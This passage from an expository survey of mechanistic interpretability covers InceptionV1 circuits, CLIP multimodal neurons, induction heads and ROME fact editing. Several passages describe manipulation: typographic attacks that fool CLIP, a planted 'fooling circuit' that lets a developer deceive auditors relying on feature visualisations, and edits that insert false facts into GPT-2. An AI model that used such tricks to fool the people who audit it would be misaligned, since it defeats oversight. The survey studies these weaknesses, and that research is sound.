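The weights provide a different kind of evidence. Layer 3a has rougher curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each of them to each curve detector in 3b. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace the curve. The later neuron therefore becomes active when the earlier layer detects short pieces of curve at the right angle all along the arc. The weights from earlier detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. The pattern rotates from one detector to the next, so anyone who understands one circuit mostly understands the others. In the following layer, neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes use the curve detectors in the ways one would expect.

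The strongest test was to build the circuit from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial version by hand, following their account of how the network combines edges into lines, lines into early curves, and early curves into full curves. The artificial circuit's responses to drawn curves came close to those of the trained neurons across a range of sizes and orientations. It handled varied colours and textures less well, so the explanation covers the main algorithm but leaves out some of what training added. The trained circuit repeats the same patterns at different rotations, which reduces what a person has to understand in its 50,000 parameters by a factor of about 50.

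The ten curve detectors also cover some orientations poorly, and neurons that respond to two different orientations at once help fill the gaps. In 2024, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for combinations of neurons rather than single neurons, found more curve features in the missing orientations. InceptionV1 therefore spreads some of what it detects over several neurons, so studying one neuron at a time would miss it.

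### Dogs, cars and neurons with several meanings

Circuits for whole objects are harder to check in such detail, but their weights can still be interpreted. InceptionV1 was trained to distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog, and over three layers it keeps separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right, each inhibiting the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had found this solution rather than a simpler one that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

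The car detector in a middle layer called 4c combines three kinds of feature from the previous layer. Window detectors excite it at the top of its field of view and inhibit it at the bottom. Wheel detectors do the reverse. Car-body detectors excite it, especially towards the bottom.

An example with made-up weights shows why position matters. Suppose a window counts +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, a wheel counts −1 at the top and +1 at the bottom, and a car body counts +1 at the bottom. An upright car, with windows above and wheels and body below, scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the wheels and windows swap places and the body stays at the bottom, the score is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The weights thus encode the fact that a car's windows are above its wheels.

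In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs, instead of keeping a separate car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, because features that rarely appear in the same place, like cars and dogs, can share them. A later section covers the theory behind this guess.

The team had already seen this result in 2017. Neuron 55 in layer 4e responded to cats, foxes and cars. Pictures optimised to activate it showed a complete cat's face with whiskers as well as the shiny front of a car, so the neuron was polysemantic and not just responding to a similarity between headlights and eyes.

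Neurons like this threatened the programme, which depended on giving each weight a meaning. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can say which of them the network uses. Olah and colleagues called this a major challenge for the research. They hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into one with a separate neuron for each feature, or to train networks that never mix features, but in 2020 they had no working method for either.

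The car example makes the problem look worse in one way. InceptionV1 had a clean car detector in one layer but not in the next, which suggests that mixing doesn't happen only because a network fails to learn clean features.

### Neurons for words and pictures in CLIP

The team next studied the part of OpenAI's CLIP model that processes images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported neurons that respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to a picture of the word "spider". Neuroscientists had reported similar neurons in people in 2005, including one that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

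Goh and colleagues checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% not yet interpretable. The sample was small, so the 76% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the researchers judged the neurons themselves.

Because the same neuron responds to a thing and to its written name, writing a word on a picture can change how CLIP labels it. CLIP's most probable label for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After the researchers wrote "pizza" across the picture eight times, the probability of "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5% and that of "pizza" rose to 83.7%. In OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, dollar signs added to a picture of a dog activated a finance neuron that also responds to piggy banks, and CLIP labelled the dog as a piggy bank. A handwritten note is often enough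 to change the label. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed testing such attacks after the team discovered that the model was using text to classify images.

It is less clear how much CLIP confuses a note with the object. These tests limited it to a fixed list of labels, none of which described an apple with a piece of paper on it. When people gave it captions that mentioned the paper, it made far fewer mistakes. Text can also improve CLIP's accuracy, which rose from 87% to 100% when Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the right answer to each picture in a standard test set.

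CLIP also showed a weakness in studying neurons by their strongest activations. A neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium strength, which is far more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would call it a geography neuron and miss its socially sensitive response to ethnicity. Cammarata and colleagues had checked the curve detector's whole range of activations, but this takes hundreds of hand-labelled images per neuron.

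CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, and sometimes even from which neighbourhood, but the team searched for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one. The model did not seem to be combining "California" with "city" either. The team suspected that it stored the information as a direction or in some more complex form.

### Whether the pictures help people

Most of this evidence depended on the judgement of the people who had developed the methods. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reported a controlled test with other people. Participants saw either pictures optimised to activate part of InceptionV1 or photographs that strongly activated that part. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

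Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time, and they were also faster and more confident. When they saw only one example, they were right 65% of the time with optimised pictures and 73% with photographs. The gap appeared among both experts and lay people. Feature visualisation therefore gives real information, but a simple search through the dataset gives more. The task somewhat favours photographs, because participants had to judge responses to other photographs. It also does not test whether people can separate a cause from something that usually accompanies it, and the main argument for optimised pictures was that they help people do this.

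*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same kind of task to compare nine image models, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Neither larger models nor models trained on more data were easier to interpret. No newer model was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old by then, and some seemed harder. This counts against Olah's guess that stronger models would use clearer concepts, at least for single units in image models. InceptionV1 may therefore have been an unusually favourable model to start with.

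Feature visualisations can also be faked. In 2023, researchers added a small "fooling circuit" to a network that made these pictures show whatever the researchers chose, without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet. This is possible because optimised pictures look nothing like photographs, so a network can process the two differently. The researchers found signs that ordinary networks also do this. They also proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very small class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

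A dishonest developer could therefore deceive an auditor who relied on these pictures alone. The findings about curves are more reliable because they are also based on photographs, drawn curves, the weights and the hand-built copy. Few other features in InceptionV1 have had as many checks.

### Whether networks learn the same features

Universality had the least support of the three claims in 2020, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four well-known image classifiers with different designs, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. The same four classifiers contained neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team had not expected this feature, so its reappearance is harder to explain as researchers finding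 what they were looking for.

They also said that finding a feature first in artificial networks and then in animals would be much stronger evidence. Some neuroscientists had suggested the detectors for fine and smooth detail as a candidate. Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, later reported mouse neurons that respond to a texture in one part of their field of view and a fixed pattern in the other. The border between the two parts tended to follow object boundaries where the level of detail changes. This closely resembles the predicted feature but doesn't match it exactly.

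There is also some evidence that higher-level features recur across models. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) found matching units in image models with different designs and training, including some that classify images and others that generate them. Because the method searched for matching units, the result shows that some features are shared, but not that most are.

Evidence for universality is weaker in language models. Gurnee and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024) compared five copies of a model that differed only in their random starting weights. They found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same text as a neuron in the other copies. Networks may still share features that correspond to directions in activation space rather than to single neurons, so this result is stronger evidence against universal neurons than against universal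 features. Barez and colleagues credit the Distill articles as a whole with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability, but still list universality as a hypothesis.

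## Attention heads that copy patterns in language models

The circuits work on InceptionV1 explained neurons by the weights between them. In transformers, the attention heads were easier to understand than the neurons. In two papers published in December 2021 and March 2022, Chris Olah's team at Anthropic described heads that complete repeated patterns, and argued that such heads may explain most of how language models learn from a prompt. Anthropic's early investors presumably helped pay for the research.

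Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3 has 96 layers. They left out the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, partly because they had made little progress in understanding MLP neurons. Later work on superposition tried to close this gap.

Other researchers had been studying attention heads for several years. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, 2019) found heads in a translation model that attended to neighbouring words, grammatically related words or rare words. They could remove most of the other heads from the part that reads the source sentence with little loss of quality. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (*What Does BERT Look At?*, 2019) studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and found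 that some heads attended to the previous or next token while others linked verbs to their objects. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, 2019) found that many of BERT's heads shared the same few attention patterns, and that switching some heads off improved its results on certain tasks.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they were following earlier studies of attention heads, which had mostly described where heads attend. They wanted to account for the whole computation, from the input tokens to the prediction.

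### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head has four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O. Let xᵢ be the residual stream vector at position i. The head multiplies xᵢ by Q to get a query, and multiplies each xⱼ, for j ≤ i, by K to get a key. It scores each position j by multiplying the query and that position's key number by number and adding up the products. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights that add up to 1. The weight that position i gives to position j is aᵢⱼ.

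The head also multiplies the vector at each position by V, adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights, and multiplies the sum by O. It adds this output to the residual stream at the current position. These steps are all matrix multiplications apart from the softmax, so they can be regrouped:

score of position j = (Qxᵢ)ᵀ(Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

output at position i = O × Σⱼ aᵢⱼVxⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(OV)xⱼ

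An attention head's query and key matrices, Q and K, matter only through their product QᵀK, which determines which tokens the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues called this the QK circuit. The value and output matrices, V and O, likewise matter only through their product OV, which they called the OV circuit. It determines what the head copies from those tokens and how that changes the prediction.

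For example, suppose the QK circuit gives two earlier tokens scores of 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into attention weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the OV circuit would raise the logit of "mind" by 5 for the first token and by 1 for the second, the head raises it by 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 1, or about 4.5. A researcher can therefore study the two circuits separately. One way is to record the attention weights from one run of the model and hold them fixed. The logits of an attention-only model are then a linear function of the input tokens, apart from a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues ignored.

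### Models with no layers and with one layer

A transformer with no layers looks up a vector for the current token and turns it straight into logits. Let tᵢ be a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token is at position i, let E be the matrix that looks up token vectors, and let U be the matrix that turns those vectors into logits. The model's output, UEtᵢ, depends only on the current token, so the best the model can do is learn how often each token follows another in the training text. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

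Adding one attention layer adds the output of every head to the stream before U acts on it. Writing h for a head and multiplying everything out gives a sum:

logits at position i = UEtᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ(UOₕVₕE)tⱼ

Each term is a path through the model from an input token to the prediction. UEtᵢ is the direct path, which skips the heads and works like the model with no layers. Every other term starts at the current token or an earlier one, passes through one head and ends at the logits. The matrix UOₕVₕE is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and its entries show how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. The attention weights come from a table of the same size, EᵀQₕᵀKₕE, whose entries show how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token.

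Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that most of this mathematics was not new, and credited Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure of paths earlier. Elhage's team used the mathematics to infer a model's behaviour directly from its weights.

The rules that Elhage and colleagues read from the weights mostly linked three tokens, an earlier one, the current one and the next. For example, if "keep" appears earlier and the current token is "in", one head raises the logit of "mind". The same head may also handle "keep … at bay". If so, it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its QK circuit handles only the first two tokens and its OV circuit only the first and third. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. This was a small but real success, since they could explain mistakes that would look senseless to someone who saw only the model's outputs.

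Most heads in the one-layer model mainly copied. By one measure, 10 of the 12 raised the logits of the tokens they attended to. Some could also copy words that split into different tokens depending on whether a space comes first. For example, " Ralph" with the space is one token, but without it the word becomes "R" and "alph". On seeing "R", such a head could attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

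Whether this counts as understanding the model is debatable, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared themselves to someone who knows how to query a large database but can't hold its contents in mind.

### How an induction head works

A one-layer model cannot look up which token followed the current token the last time it appeared. The attention score for an earlier position depends on the token there, the current token and sometimes the distance between them, but not on the token just before that position. The model can therefore copy only those earlier tokens that would plausibly come next based on the training text.

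With two layers, a head in the second can use the output of a head in the first through its query, key or value. In the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the important connection was through the key, and it produced induction heads. These find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

Suppose a model has read the sequence A B C A and is about to predict the fifth token. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token into part of the residual stream. By the second layer, each position holds information about its own token and, in other dimensions, the token before it.

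| Position | Token | Preceding token on record | Matches the current token, A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 (current) | A | C | no |

The induction head in the second layer makes its query from the current token, A. It makes its keys from the records of preceding tokens, so the query matches the key at position 2. If the match scores 4 and the other positions score 0, the softmax gives position 2 about 95% of the attention. The OV circuit copies the token at that position, B, and not the record that produced the match. If the circuit raises the logit of a fully attended token by 10, the logit of B rises by about 9.5, A's by 0.3 and C's by 0.2, so the model predicts B.

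This procedure does not depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about language are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights, because a matrix that copies or matches tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens reinforce themselves. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching and the copying part. Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a matrix copies every token, but random matrices would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

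Connections through the value seemed to matter much less. They create what Elhage and colleagues called virtual heads, which move information in two hops, but removing these paths while holding the attention weights fixed changed the model's loss only slightly. Olah later reported that a software error had made one diagram understate how much the heads interact. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the minimal account above is incomplete.

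Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured how much the simple account of induction heads leaves out in similar two-layer models. He replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and compared the result with removing the head altogether. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of what the previous-token head contributed. For the induction head, the simple rule recovered about 65%, and extending it to match pairs of preceding tokens as well added another 10%. The basic idea is right, but about a quarter of what the induction head does remains unexplained.

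### A sudden change during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads perform most of the in-context learning in large models too. In-context learning is the use of information in the prompt without changing the weights. It interested them for safety reasons, because it makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to predict. Some researchers also worried that a model might run a hidden optimisation process while processing the prompt, but Olsson and colleagues saw no sign of one.

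Olsson and colleagues could not trace the weights through MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. This definition makes induction heads easy to find in any transformer, but heads that meet it may use different circuits. In GPT-2, the researchers saw evidence of another circuit, in which an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head shifts that position forward by one.

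"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 language models over the course of training and reported more than 50,000 tests that each removed one attention head. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and the researchers saved 200 snapshots of each. The larger models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with about 15 snapshots each.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" scored in-context learning by subtracting the average loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A model that uses the context well should predict the later token better. If the loss falls by 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

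In every model with more than one layer, this gain rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 when training had covered roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then hardly changed. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed a bump. In the largest models this happened only 1% or 2% of the way through training. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such change.

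The opening of the first Harry Potter novel illustrates what the models had learned. After the change, they were much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as one would expect from models that copy patterns, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments for their proposal and rated each one themselves. These are their ratings for the strong claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

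| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads form just as in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
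| Some of the heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should improve later predictions | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models develop much as small ones do | – | – | Analogy |

Olsson and colleagues pointed out that something else could explain the timing. This may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and several other useful mechanisms at once. The larger models also had so few snapshots that two changes could easily seem to coincide.

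To test the connection more directly, they altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key at one position with the key from the position before:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. This gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this alteration, one-layer models went through the sudden change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the change in small models. It doesn't rule out other mechanisms in large models, because the team tried the alteration only with one and two layers.

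The strongest evidence came from removing heads. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Results from models with MLPs are harder to interpret, because removing a head can disturb neurons that depended on its output for other reasons. The team had no full set of removals for its large models, where the compute required rises steeply, so its evidence about the models people actually use was mostly correlational.

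Olsson and colleagues found suggestive examples in a 13-billion-parameter model. One induction head followed a sentence through English, French and German, attending to the word to be translated next. Another handled a made-up labelling task in which a month and an animal meant 0, a month and a fruit meant 1, a colour and an animal meant 2, and a colour and a fruit meant 3. On problems like this, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, even though the words were different. The researchers thought such heads might use the same circuit to match meanings instead of exact tokens, but they had picked the examples by hand and couldn't trace the circuits behind them.

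Another of their findings should have raised more doubt about the score. After the sudden change, the score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The large models were better at predicting every token, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not cover. The score therefore does not capture what makes a large model so much better at following a prompt.

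### Whether induction heads drive in-context learning

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model works out how to continue. For example, after several pairs of opposites and the word "tall", the model should answer "short". Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning, but measured in-context learning with a score that did not depend on their choice of tasks.

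Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, showed that this choice largely determines the answer. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which two other groups had discovered. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task. To find one, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and replace the head's output with the average. If the right answer becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task.

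Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the outputs of up to 20% of the heads with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Doing this to function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than doing it to induction heads, especially in larger models.

Removing induction heads also lowered few-shot accuracy somewhat, as earlier studies had found, but part of the drop came from an overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. The top 2% of each were mostly different heads, and in seven models they shared none, but function-vector heads tended to score higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads and removed only other induction heads, few-shot accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as when they removed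 heads at random.

The 2022 score gave nearly the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for this score than function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered more than random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in their own small models. Yin and Steinhardt recommended calling the score "token-loss difference" to prevent further confusion.

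How much this weakens the original proposal depends partly on how one counts heads that both copy and do abstract tasks. Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads matter in large models because some of them do both. Such a head could also rank high as a function-vector head, and Yin and Steinhardt's stricter test would then leave it intact. Their result is therefore strongest as evidence against the importance of heads that only copy.

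Evidence from training also suggests that induction heads play some part in few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt tracked seven models during training and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none had changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

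*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reported that suppressing the formation of induction heads during training worsened in-context learning, while strengthening it improved in-context learning. This is causal evidence, which the 2022 timing argument lacked. But the experiment measured in-context learning with a version of the 2022 score, so it does not establish the effect on few-shot learning.

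Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) confirmed in eight small open models that the strongest induction head contributes to a copying score, but found that switching off the MLP in the same layer had a similar or larger effect. In a model with 70 million parameters, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP. Olsson and colleagues had warned that MLPs might matter in this way.

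Funding connected with AI risk has also supported some of this later research. Yin held a Vitalik Buterin fellowship in AI existential safety. Coefficient Giving partly funded *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) through an unrestricted gift.

The newest comparison came from Munich and Google, with support from German research funders. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues trained three models of up to 3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew from four layers by duplicating blocks of them, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference, as Yin and Steinhardt had found.

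The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, on both measures. In the grown model, the 12 strongest induction heads came from four heads in the original four layers, and ten of the 12 came from two of those four. Induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one. How much a model depends on induction heads therefore varies with how it was built, even among models of similar depth trained on the same text.

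## Where a language model stores a fact

An induction head can copy only what is already in the prompt. When a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the answer has to come from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find which weights, and then to change them so that the model would give a different answer.

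This is one of the clearer cases of effective altruist money supporting interpretability research, because Kevin Meng, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov acknowledge an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy in the paper. Two programmes of DARPA, the US military's research agency, also funded Meng and Bau, and the Israel Science Foundation and the Azrieli Foundation funded Belinkov. The paper doesn't give the amounts. Its first version appeared in February 2022, and Open Philanthropy lists its award to Bau as made in April, so the grant probably paid for the later stages of the work and not for the original idea. The main method predated the paper, and Belinkov had helped to develop it.

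### Swapping activations between runs

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so researchers needed a way to test what an activation causes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed one from statistics in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their illness. The drug then has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. In a neural network, the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

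Vig and colleagues used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. That change is the total effect. To get a neuron's indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it has when the sentence contains "man". To get the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". The comparison is exact because the same model can process both sentences, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and go without it.

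In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on one set of sentences as changing all of them. This makes the bias look more concentrated than it is, because many of the remaining heads had the opposite effect.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used swaps to test whether a model follows a particular algorithm. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "Dance" implies "move", and negation reverses the implication, so "not move" implies "not dance". A simple algorithm would work out how the two words are related and reverse the answer if the sentences contain "not". If BERT does this, one of its vectors should hold the relation between the words. Moving that vector from one example to another should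 flip the answer if the word pairs are related differently, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues tried about seven million swaps at one promising location, covering every pairing of their 2,678 examples. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which the answers changed just as the algorithm predicts. Groups that large would almost never arise by chance. But together they cover less than a tenth of the examples, which is why the title includes the word "partially".

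Copying activations from one run into another is now called activation patching, and researchers later refined it to trace whole circuits.

### Three runs on one sentence

Meng and colleagues called their version causal tracing. It takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers record its activations. When Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced this sentence, "Seattle" had a probability of 92.3%.
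2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, which the model reads as the four tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.1%.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again, but at one token position and one layer they put back the residual stream vector from the clean run. The model then computes the remaining layers as usual.

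If the third run brings "Seattle" back, the restored vector carried enough of the missing information to recover the fact. Repeating this for every position and layer maps where the information is.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The table gives the average probability of the right word.

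| What they restored | Where it helped most | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (corrupted run) | – | 8.5% |
| One residual stream vector in the subject | Last subject token, around layer 15 | 15.0% |
| Ten successive MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 15.0% |
| Ten successive attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 16.5% |
| Everything (clean run) | – | 27.0% |

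The late effect at the end of the prompt was expected, since the model's prediction is read off there. The early effect was new, and it showed that the model's middle layers already hold information pointing to Seattle once the model has processed "le", long before it has to produce the name of a city.

The maps make the location look more precise than it is. Restoring the best single layer recovers about a third of the lost probability on average. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact recovers about 60% of it (19.5 percentage points), so the best layer varies a good deal between facts. Because restoring a single MLP output did almost nothing, the team restored ten at a time, a fifth of the model's depth.

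The last subject token was also not always the important one. For "Windows Media Player", the word "Windows" was enough for the model to retrieve the manufacturer. The general pattern still appeared in models of up to 20 billion parameters, although attention in the early layers seemed to matter more in some of them.

A further experiment pointed to the MLPs. Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the last subject token while freezing all of that token's MLPs in their corrupted state. Vectors from low layers then lost most of their effect, while those from higher layers kept it. The low layers must therefore supply something the middle MLPs need, and the higher layers carry the result. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs retrieve properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

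### Rewriting one fact

To test this account, they built an editing method called ROME, for rank-one model editing. An MLP has two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, produces the neurons' activations, and the second, W, turns these into the layer's output. ROME treats W as a store of pairs. The activations at the last subject token are a key k that identifies the subject, and the output Wk is a value that holds its properties. (These keys and values have nothing to do with those of attention heads.)

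To move the Space Needle to another city, ROME first computes its key k\*, averaged over about 50 short random texts that end in its name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model name the new city when the MLP outputs it. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the building stays a building. Only then does ROME change the weights:

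new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of other text sampled by the team from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*. Of all matrices that do this, the new W causes the smallest total squared error on the old keys. The change to W is a column times a row, which is what "rank one" means.

An example with made-up numbers shows what C does. Suppose keys have two coordinates, the output is one number, and W = (2, 1). The new key is (1, 1), which gives 3, but the output should be 8. Other keys tend to have larger values in the first coordinate, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), Λ = 5 / 1.25 = 4, and the update is (1, 4). The new W is (3, 5), which gives 8. The update mostly changes the second coordinate, where it disturbs less of what is already stored.

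According to Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, Bau had earlier used the same algebra on image generators to make them produce images of horses wearing hats or trees growing out of church towers.

For language models, the team collected 21,919 false statements, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After each edit they asked three things: whether the model preferred the new answer to the true one, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether similar subjects, such as the Louvre, kept their true answers. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of the statements:

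| Method | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every serious method could insert the statement. The other methods either failed when the prompt was reworded or also changed the model's answers about subjects that should have stayed the same, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. The test is lenient, since the new answer only has to be more probable than the true one, but on reworded prompts ROME made it more probable by an average of 63 percentage points.

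Fifteen volunteers also compared text from models edited with ROME against text from models edited with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

### The layer that holds a fact and the layer to edit

Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and carried over best to new wordings at layer 18, very close to where tracing had found the largest MLP effect. The researchers took this as confirmation that they had found where and how the model stores facts.

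But this compares one average with another. Peter Hase, a student researcher at Google, and his colleagues asked whether the match also holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each one at several layers. Many facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that existing methods edited. Edits at layer 6 worked very slightly worse for facts that tracing placed there, with a correlation of −0.13, although they should have worked better if tracing shows where to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

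Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and that adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

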